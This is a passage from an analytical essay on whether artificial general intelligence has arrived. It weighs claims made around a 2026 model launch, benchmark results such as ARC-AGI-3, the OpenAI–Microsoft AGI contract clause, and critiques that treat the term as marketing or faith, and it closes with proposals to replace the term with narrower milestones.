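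Fridman's definition is useful because two observers could agree on whether an AI had met it. However, an AI could build a $1 billion company on one popular product without having most of the abilities that other definitions require. Huang's evidence was also indirect. According to TechSpot, he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and imagined agents designing influencers or running online communities. In the same podcast, he said 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building Nvidia.

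Huang made his second claim on September 6, the Sunday after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when he congratulated the company on X and wrote "AGI has arrived". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) covered the post, and Fox Business reproduced it in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The post gives the number of Nvidia chips used to train Astra but no definition of AGI or test for it. On an earnings call in August, TechSpot reports, he had called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Researchers have always called a system that qualifies only for certain tasks narrow AI.

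Brockman was more cautious than his slogan about the "AGI era". He told reporters that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about now, and Fried quotes him as saying "it might be about this model". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but said AGI had turned out to be a "blurry thing".

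This is largely a prediction about what people will believe. A survey could check it in a few years, but no benchmark score for Astra can confirm it now. Brockman considers it a detail whether an assistant stores memories in the model itself or in a notebook, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt.

### Astra and the older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. It notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

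Astra had results on many recent benchmarks. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very difficult mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The evidence on older proposed tests was thinner. The AGI Society cites results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it.

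Other proposals on the list are further from what a language model normally does. To pass Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar home. The Robot Student Test requires it to earn a university degree, and Nilsson's employment test measures whether it can do the jobs people are paid to do. The AGI Society notes that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

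It also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it.

The AGI Society concludes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", which leaves Huang's claim unproven but does not refute it. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, goes further. She does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no stable definition exists to judge it against. But the lack of a definition weakens her conclusion as much as it weakens Huang's.

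### The ARC-AGI-3 result

The most striking evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, uses Chollet's idea of learning efficiency to define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games, all of which people can solve, require an agent to work out the rules and aim, then plan and carry out a solution.

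ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, both records at the time. The standard harness let Astra carry forward any notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's reasoning and compressed long histories using OpenAI's own methods.

Astra's scores at different reasoning-effort settings help explain the gap. In the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the other harness, they were at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". This suggests that Astra could usually work out the games but lost track of what it had worked out when it had to rely on its notes. Someone who judges the whole product will care more about the 99.9%. ARC Prize, however, believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the benchmark in the standard harness,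 which Astra did not do.

Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure, and acknowledges that they did not. This is good evidence against the view that models can only repeat stored answers. But the count includes only Astra's actions inside each game, so it does not show how much of its vast training was relevant.

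ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real situations are often open-ended. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but not the rest of human intelligence. He was confident that someone would find a trivial task that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not.

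### Success without reliability

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues that a model can do well on benchmarks and still be unreliable elsewhere. Developers may train it on the benchmark or very similar material, and its performance may then drop when conditions change slightly. The paper cites research on medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes to the data.

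They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement. The models tended to give confident ratings even when the material stated that the evidence was uncertain.

This experiment bears on Chen and colleagues' reply about hallucination, that people also have false memories and make confident mistakes. A coworker who is sometimes wrong but says when she is unsure is much easier to work with, because others know which of her answers to check. If models can't say when they are unsure, pointing to human error is a weaker defence.

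The economic evidence in the reply is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Businesses may take years to reorganise around a technology that already works, so slow gains do not show that it lacks general intelligence. Most of the studies they cite date from 2025 or earlier. These studies are good evidence about the models of that time, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments on Astra to find out whether it has the same faults.

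### The ten tasks

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote that reply, has also committed to a pass mark. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if they cannot, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if they can.

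The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours and writing long, bug-free programs from a plain description. Three others require a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality discovery. A system can fail only two tasks and still pass, so it must complete at least one of these three, a standard few people could meet. Marcus and Brundage took their criteria from two essays, one about AGI and one about matching leading humans, so passing requires more than most definitions of AGI do.

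In the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus's reaction to Astra in September 2026. Marcus found it impressive but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He also felt vindicated because he had argued for years that AI needs to build symbolic models of the world. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra had recorded the rules and objects of each game in a compact notation of its own. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could also cite this result as support for their view, since they had written in 2023 that neural networks learn symbolic representations naturally during training.

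### Originality, learning and driving

Two of the researchers who pioneered AGI also think something is missing. Goertzel told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, only more slowly, and that it still lacks a creative spark. This is one user's impression, and a system could match an ordinary person's abilities without exceeding his. Bach thinks the missing ability is learning from far less reading.

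The dispute has since extended to superintelligence. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Two days later, El Cronista reports, Elon Musk wrote that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived", without identifying a model. AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots cannot match what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

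Chen and colleagues could treat driving as a motor skill, separate from intelligence, although LeCun's 20-hour figure is also about how quickly people learn, and drivers have to anticipate what others on the road will do. His examples are strong evidence that AI is not yet far better than people at nearly everything, but weaker evidence that it lacks general intelligence, because many intelligent people cannot drive.

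### Have the sceptics moved the goalposts?

People who believe AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that once a program solved a problem, people stopped regarding the solution as a sign of intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attribute the resistance partly to a wish to keep humans special, though they also recognise healthy scepticism about tests. Even if sceptics do have that wish, they could still be right that AGI has not arrived. A better check is to use criteria that people wrote down before the systems existed.

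For decades after Turing described his test in 1950, passing it seemed nearly impossible and would have been a strong sign of AGI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* In 2025 researchers had people chat for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, and the participants took the model for the human 73% of the time. Anyone who once treated the test as decisive and now dismisses it has changed their standard after a model met it. But many people doubted the test long before 2025. The simple chatbot Eliza convinced some users in the 1960s that it understood them, and in 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman passed a Turing test competition while lacking most human abilities.

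The charge fits the other cases less well. ARC Prize issued its warning before Astra existed, and Marcus and Brundage fixed their tasks and pass mark in advance. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, and neither Huang nor Brockman offered a measurement showing that Astra meets the Charter's definition. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a weaker argument when they say that current models fail the original standards for AGI, because one of the standards they cite, Legg and Hutter's, has no passing score.

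*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consulting firm Forrester, says the firm predicted that a first stage of AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and that this is now happening. Forrester defines that stage as a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could fit this definition without meeting either of the Charter's requirements, which are high autonomy and the ability to do most kinds of valuable work.

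Some of those who say AGI has arrived also use an easier standard than the original, because they leave out physical work. Gubrud's 1997 description included it, so LeCun is close to Gubrud's standard when he asks for a machine that can drive.

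## The case that AGI is a marketing term or an article of faith

Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman both had something to gain by announcing that AGI had arrived, since Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to AI companies and Brockman's, OpenAI, was launching a product. Some critics think interests like these explain the term's popularity better than any technical finding does. They argue that companies use "AGI" to attract money while avoiding any test they could fail. Other critics compare belief in AGI to religious faith, with a promised salvation, a feared apocalypse and a predicted date that keeps changing. The same writers often make both arguments, although someone can have a financial interest in promoting AGI without believing in it, and vice versa.

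The argument that AGI is a marketing term has three premises: speakers change the term's meaning to suit their interests, the term attracts private and public money, and nobody who uses it has to commit to a test.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best evidence that commercial interests shape the meaning of AGI comes from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. As Goldman explains, one clause restricted Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could make that decision, and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so prematurely.

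The companies reportedly also agreed on a financial definition of AGI. Their 2023 contract tied it to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Trenches' newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which cites reporting by The Information. Willison, who has compiled a history of the clause, quotes a report that $100 billion was roughly the total profit to which OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. On this definition, which was not based on a theory of intelligence, AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

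This is closer to an operational definition than most because accountants can check a profit, although "could generate" is more open to dispute than "has generated" would be. Its weakness is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A program that only places advertisements would meet the profit definition if it earned $100 billion, but a system that can do every job a person can do would not meet it if the company that built it gave it away.

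In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent expert panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, according to the announcement that Willison quotes. The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer end its own obligations by declaring AGI. But two panels would reliably agree only if they shared a test and a pass mark.

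Six months later, the companies removed AGI from the payment terms. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20% and says the quoted phrase appears to refer to the AGI clause. At the Astra briefing in September, Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

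Under the original clause, an early declaration of AGI would have helped OpenAI and a late one would have helped Microsoft. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not expect AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" to arrive soon, and that he called self-declared AGI "benchmark hacking". That view suited his company, though he may have been right.

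A Wired report that Goldman cites is more direct evidence. According to Wired, people at OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress might make it harder for the company to announce AGI. If the report is accurate, some people at OpenAI saw a method of measurement as a possible commercial problem.

None of this shows that AGI has no technical meaning. Insurers and their customers argue about what counts as a flood because a payment depends on the answer, but anyone can still measure the height of the water. AGI differs in that researchers have several competing scales for it instead of an agreed unit.

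### The retreat from the word and its return

Executives' public statements show a similar pattern. In January 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". By August, Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term".

Goldman links this change to the release of GPT-5 that month, which disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also changed his tone. In April 2025 he had said that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but that summer he urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

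Other executives made similar criticisms over the following months. Gizmodo reports that Marc Benioff of Salesforce called AGI marketing "hypnosis" and said he was "extremely suspect" of anyone who promoted it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he had "always disliked" the term, and Daniela Amodei, its president, called it "outdated".

In September 2026, OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era". A few days earlier, Altman had told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). This is a personal blog, and so a weak source for a quotation, but the remark fits what Altman had said on television a year before.

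Observers disagree about why companies retreated from the word. A market strategist told Goldman that the change was healthy because markets reward execution rather than vague talk of superintelligence. Gizmodo's explanation is that large language models cannot reach AGI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thinks companies want to avoid regulation. He said it was "smarter for them to just talk about AGI in private with their investors".

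Tegmark's explanation complicates the argument that talk of AGI is promotional. If executives who predict AGI are courting investors and those who dismiss the word are avoiding regulators, critics can find a self-interested motive for any statement. Both explanations could be true, because companies address different audiences, but public statements alone cannot confirm them. Comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells regulators in the same month would be a better test.

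A more innocent explanation is that executives changed their minds as the evidence changed. GPT-5 was less impressive than they had hoped, and Astra was more impressive. This explanation fits the timing about as well as promotion does. However, Altman complained in 2025 that people used the term "AGI" in too many ways for it to be useful, and a stronger model does not fix that.

Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman said of progress toward AGI, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there". He described a system that could do almost any intellectual task at a computer while remaining uneven, but he did not give a scale for measuring the 20 to 30% still missing. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, by contrast, readers could see which domains had lost it points and dispute the weights.

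The statements therefore support a modest version of the claim that AGI is a marketing term, in which several executives used the term when it helped them and dropped it when it became awkward. Dario Amodei fits this pattern less well because he already avoided the term while others used it freely, although he made equally large promises about what he called "powerful AI". Altman and Brockman's disagreement within a single week also counts against a coordinated campaign, which would presumably have kept their statements consistent.

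### How the promise attracts money

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", by which it means that the imagined benefit is so large and vague that it takes priority over every other aim. For example, Schmidt answered concerns about AI's energy use by arguing that people are badly organised to solve climate change, so it would be better to build the data centres and let AGI solve it.

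This kind of argument is hard to answer because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous value, and nobody can check either number. Suppose a town is considering a data centre that would cost it $50 million in water and electricity. If the operator promises 200 jobs, the council can compare the jobs with the cost. If the operator instead claims that the centre has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about AGI, and that AGI would be worth $1,000 trillion, the expected benefit is $1 billion, or 20 times the cost. The same reasoning works in reverse, because a one-in-a-million chance of an equally large disaster would cancel the benefit.

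The AI Now Institute accepts that people promised quick technical solutions to social problems long before AGI, but it complains that AGI's promoters, unlike earlier ones, don't have to show how their technology would work. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender argue that the term "AGI" lets a program that is good at predicting words pass for one that could do science on its own or fill gaps in social services. But one of their examples, the governor of California's suggestion that AI could help with traffic and homelessness, is about AI in general rather than AGI.

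There is good evidence that the promise of AGI attracts private capital. At a press conference with President Trump in January 2025, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank said that AGI was "coming very, very soon". The event launched Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. SoftBank then led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI. Son was promoting the technology, but he also put his company's money into it, which suggests he believed at least some of what he said.

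The evidence about public money is weaker. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI help to justify public spending, but Stargate, which the president endorsed, is backed mostly by technology companies. They also mention a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives included in a 2025 funding bill, but such a ban would help AI companies without giving them any money.

Promoters could raise money for AI without the term "AGI". The AI Now Institute's clearest example of public spending is the Strategic Computing Initiative, into which the Reagan administration put about $1 billion in the 1980s. The programme promised broad advances in AI, partly out of fear of Japanese competition, and failed even by its own standards. It began years before anyone is known to have used the term AGI, so it was the promise of powerful machines that attracted the money. The same promise attracted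 investors to Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its name refers to superintelligence rather than AGI, and investors valued it at $30 billion by March 2025.

### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this works. Ordinary hype forms around a product and tends to fade when the product arrives and falls short of people's expectations. "Deep hype" involves a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which makes the promise "nearly impossible to verify in the present".

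The process begins with uncertainty about what AGI is, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money. Company leaders fill these gaps with vivid scenarios, such as abundance for everyone or settling the galaxy. Belsunces Gonçalves calls these "sociotechnical fictions", because they are works of imagination presented with the authority of science. The scenarios attract investors, especially venture capitalists, who accept many failures in return for a few enormous successes. The investment pays for larger models and data centres, and visible progress such as ChatGPT then makes the scenarios more believable, which attracts further investment.

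Uncertainty about the consequences of AGI adds to the effect. Governments have a reason to hurry if AGI might decide a contest between the United States and China, and the people building it can present themselves as its responsible guardians if it might destroy humanity. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures. It offers identity and financial services for a world transformed by AI, so Altman is involved in selling both the technology and a remedy for its effects.

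Vagueness also helps promoters recover from failure. If a new model disappoints, the company can call it a step towards AGI, predict a slightly later date for AGI or adjust the definition a little. A company has little left to say if it promises that a drug will lower blood sugar by a stated amount and the trial fails.

This explains well how enthusiasm could last for decades without a result. But the evidence is a set of statements that Belsunces Gonçalves chose because they illustrate the idea. The paper does not compare AGI with a technology whose promoters made equally large promises and kept them. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as a fiction partly because it "is not technically feasible", after earlier describing its feasibility as strongly controversial. Some of what the paper calls fiction would turn out to be a forecast if AGI is feasible.

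The paper's history of the term is also incomplete. It credits the term to Goertzel and Pennachin in 2007 and uses Goertzel's political views to help explain what AGI is for. Gubrud had used the term ten years earlier, and Goertzel's circle had little money or prestige when they took it up in the early 2000s, so companies did not invent it to raise capital.

That reply only concerns the word's origin, though, and a term can begin in research and become promotional later. The AI Now Institute gives roughly this history, saying that companies first used AGI as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival people's and later made it "central to their marketing efforts".

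### What a motive can prove

The motives behind claims about AGI are large and are a reason to give less weight to unsupported claims, but they make no difference to a result that other people can check. A pharmaceutical company also profits when people believe that its drug works, so a regulator asks for a trial rather than concluding that the drug is useless. The ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra through ARC-AGI-3 itself, so OpenAI's wish for a high score doesn't make that score wrong.

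Critics also have interests in this debate. Hanna and Bender end their essay by recommending their own book on the subject, *The AI Con*. Such interests should not be a reason to dismiss what they or Altman say about AGI.

The premise that AGI commits nobody to a test is true of many public statements, but not of the term itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere have published tests for AGI and criticised one another's methods. An earlier AI Now report, which Belsunces Gonçalves quotes, was therefore wrong to call AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere".

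Some critics also rely on the term having a meaning. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates Astra, so it is weak evidence about current systems. But the respondents could hardly have judged what would produce AGI without some idea of what it was, so a critic who cites their judgment cannot also call the term empty.

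Executives and investors often use the term AGI to promote something, and the promise behind it has helped them raise a great deal of money. That doesn't make AGI only a marketing term, because researchers also use it for a target they are trying to measure.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The argument about faith has a different starting point, which is that many people who want to build AGI sincerely believe in it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, set out to explain where that belief came from. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in 2024, Gebru and Torres trace it to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym:

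- transhumanism, which aims to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits
- extropianism, an early transhumanist movement that looked forward to unlimited improvement
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligent machines will abruptly transform the world
- cosmism, which in its modern form hopes that humans will merge with machines and spread through space
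- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning and much concerned with AI
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good
- longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future is a central moral priority

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They say the movement's racism, classism and ableism remain widespread among people building AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps developers avoid accountability.

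Some evidence supports the first step, which links the builders to the movements. Goertzel wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, in which he imagined people uploading their minds and roaming the universe. Kurzweil is a leading singularitarian. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has said that if AGI solves problems such as disease and energy, people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy".

The overlap is partial. Globaia, which summarises the paper for a general audience, cautions that not everyone associated with these movements holds all of the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to the movements. Gubrud, for example, came to AGI through concern about military stability. People in these movements also disagree about what to do. Goertzel opposes central control of AI, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone,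 wants to shut down its development.

One objection to the argument from eugenics against AGI is that it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, but researchers who find his politics repellent still use his correlation coefficient because it works. Similarly, the history of AGI does not show whether a machine could match human abilities, or whether one already has.

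The history of eugenics is more relevant to values. Calling one system "more intelligent" than another requires choosing which abilities to count, and eugenicists made such choices with terrible consequences. That is a reason to look carefully at whose abilities a test of AGI treats as standard. But any fault has to be found in the test itself, so Chollet's formula and the ten-domain score have to be examined separately.

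Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build a system that is supposed to know everything. A system meant to do anything anyone asks is much harder to test than a bridge, which engineers can test against the load it was designed to carry. This argument doesn't depend on what Gebru and Torres say about the history of eugenics.

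### Salvation, doom and a moving date

Others compare AGI with religion more directly. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, likens excitement about AGI to eschatology, the part of theology concerned with the end of the world. Hanna and Bender describe a belief in a "robot god" who will rescue people from themselves. In MIT Technology Review in October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven likened AGI to a conspiracy theory. Any resemblance has to be in how believers handle contrary evidence, since conspiracy theories usually involve a secret plot and AI companies announce their plans publicly.

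Promises of salvation are easy to find. Hassabis has talked about curing terrible diseases and finding new sources of energy, and Son called the present "the beginning of our golden age". Lawfare's review of a book by Adam Becker describes a shared vision of an "immortal future in space" with unlimited energy. But a promise can be large without being religious. People promised to eradicate smallpox, for example, and succeeded. Altman has also made a far more modest prediction, that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way".

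Predictions of doom are just as common. The investor Ian Hogarth warned that "God-like AI" could lead to the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race", and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also regards AI as a possible threat to human survival. Hanna and Bender see the predictions of doom and paradise as parts of a single story, in which a machine with the right values brings paradise and one with the wrong values kills everyone. Yet people who study nuclear war also describe the possible end of civilisation, and they rely on known weapons and effects. Predictions of AI doom should likewise be judged by the reasons for them, not by their resemblance to the Book of Revelation.

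The best-known sign of religious feeling about AGI is that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" Brockman's phrase "spiritual concept" is another. Both are signs of strong commitment in at least one company. But chanting isn't necessarily religious, since football crowds and sales teams do it too, and people who revere something can still measure it correctly.

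A predicted date for AGI that keeps moving would be more serious, because followers of a failed prophecy also move the date and keep believing. Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction, for example, had failed by 1985. Altman said in late 2024 that AGI might come in 2025, but OpenAI did not claim to have achieved it that year. In April 2024, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any person by around the end of 2025.

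But Belsunces Gonçalves mostly shows that different people have named different dates, not that any of them postponed their own. In 2011, long before the present boom, Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and Hassabis said that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Brockman moved his date closer. Early in 2026 he expected AGI within a couple of years, and by September he personally thought it was here. A sceptic could reply that he had lowered the standard, which is hard to rule out because he never stated one.

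### Can believers be proved wrong?

Immunity to refutation is the most important of the claimed resemblances, since a belief that nothing could disprove isn't scientific. Some statements about AI come close to being irrefutable. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. That could mean early 2030 if "a few" is two, or about 2038 if it is five, so he could be wrong by eight years without anyone being able to show it.

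Dated forecasts are easier to judge. Simon was wrong, and so was Musk, unless one defines "smarter" very generously. But Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, so he won't have been shown to be wrong if it doesn't. A grader would need many of his forecasts to check whether the things he called 50% likely happened about half the time.

A predicted date for AGI also can't be tested without a definition. AGI had arrived by 2023 under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, but it still hasn't under Gubrud's, because no machine can yet run a mine. Marcus and Brundage disagree about AI, but they avoided this problem by agreeing on ten tasks, a deadline and judges for their bet.

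A goal can also have a clear test even if its predicted date keeps moving. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nuclear fusion as a technology that, like AGI, always seems just out of reach. Fusion researchers have missed many deadlines, but their over-optimism did not turn fusion into a religion. Their goal is a power station that produces more electricity than it uses, and an engineer with a meter could tell whether they had reached it.

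Defenders of the AI companies can also point out that laboratories have paused work or held back models over safety concerns, at some loss to themselves. This counts against the view that their talk of danger is only advertising, because a company that just wanted to look powerful could issue a warning and carry on selling. It is less useful as evidence about AGI, because a model that can break into computer networks, for example, is dangerous whether or not it is generally intelligent. A pause can also be good publicity, so it matters how much the company gives up, and abandoning a finished product is stronger evidence of real concern than delaying a launch by a week.

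The comparison to religion therefore fits some believers in AGI but is little evidence about AGI itself. Hopes of salvation and fears of doom are common among people who build AI. The record of shifting predictions for AGI's arrival is mixed. Some claims about AGI can't be refuted as stated, but the people making them could fix that by naming a test and a deadline.

### Telling a promotional use from a technical one

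Someone who uses AGI as a technical term should be able to say what would count as failure before seeing the results, because a standard chosen afterwards can be made to fit them. If OpenAI had announced in August 2026 that a model would be AGI when it outperformed experienced professionals on a published list of jobs, its claim in September would have been easy to assess.

It also matters which results a company publishes. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI has its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks, GDPval, which covers 44 occupations and is closer to the Charter's wording than a mathematics test. OpenAI published many scores for Astra at the launch but no GDPval result. There may be an ordinary reason for the omission, and GDPval tests short tasks, not whole jobs. Still, a company using the Charter's definition as a technical standard would have had good reason to include the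 result, especially if it was disappointing.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences would also help to separate the two uses. If it tells investors that AGI is two years away and tells a legislature that the term means nothing, at least one of those statements is probably promotional. Investor presentations, contracts and testimony would be better evidence than interviews, because lawyers have read them and people can be held to them.

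A reader without access to such documents can try replacing "AGI" with its definition to see whether the claim can be checked. Someone could check "Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", starting by asking for the figures. Brockman's slogan leaves nothing to check, because substituting his own description of AGI turns it into "Welcome to the era of a mission concept or spiritual concept".

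## The case for replacing the term with narrower ones

If replacing the word "AGI" with a definition makes a claim easier to check, people could drop the word and state the definition every time. Several researchers recommend roughly this. Unlike critics who see the term as only marketing or faith, they take seriously the questions behind it, such as whether AI will cause mass unemployment or escape human control. They disagree about what to ask instead. Some want precise milestones, others want different goals for the field, and two computer scientists doubt that any threshold will bring the effects people expect.

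### A term that worked from a distance

Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The fuzziness did little harm in the early 2000s, when the term only had to distinguish AGI from narrow AI and every version of AGI was still far off. By 2026, the best systems met some people's definitions but fell well short of others'. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

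AI capabilities are uneven, so systems will probably meet some definitions of AGI long before others. If AI had instead progressed smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

Toner finds that people use the term for two purposes. Some want to say that AI still has a long way to improve, and she suggests they say exactly that, or use "superintelligence". Others want to predict a sharp change in the world. She asks them to name the milestone that would cause it:

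- Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.
- AI as adaptable as humans could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI, which no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else, could dispense with them.
- AI that is conscious, or deserves moral consideration for some other reason, should change how people treat it.

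With this list, nobody has to decide whether the forgetful office assistant described earlier is AGI. Someone worried about employment would ask how quickly it could learn a new job, and someone worried about human survival would ask whether it could keep a power station running.

Her advice on "superintelligence" may not last as long. She recommends the word because superintelligence is still far enough from today's systems to indicate a direction, as AGI was twenty years ago. But a commenter on her essay already saw misleading definitions of the word spreading, and Elon Musk has since declared that superintelligence has arrived. By Toner's reasoning, the word becomes less useful as such claims multiply.

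### The drive to the Bay Area

AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the pursuit of AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. Two people leaving Chicago, about 2,000 miles away, can agree on that destination without specifying San Francisco or San Jose. The two cities are about 50 miles apart, so the choice barely affects the first days of driving, but near the end it determines which road to take.

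On this view, disagreement about AGI should grow as the target gets nearer, even if the concept was always sound, so the present confusion is poor evidence that the term never meant anything. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, makes a similar point about forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the predicted wait.

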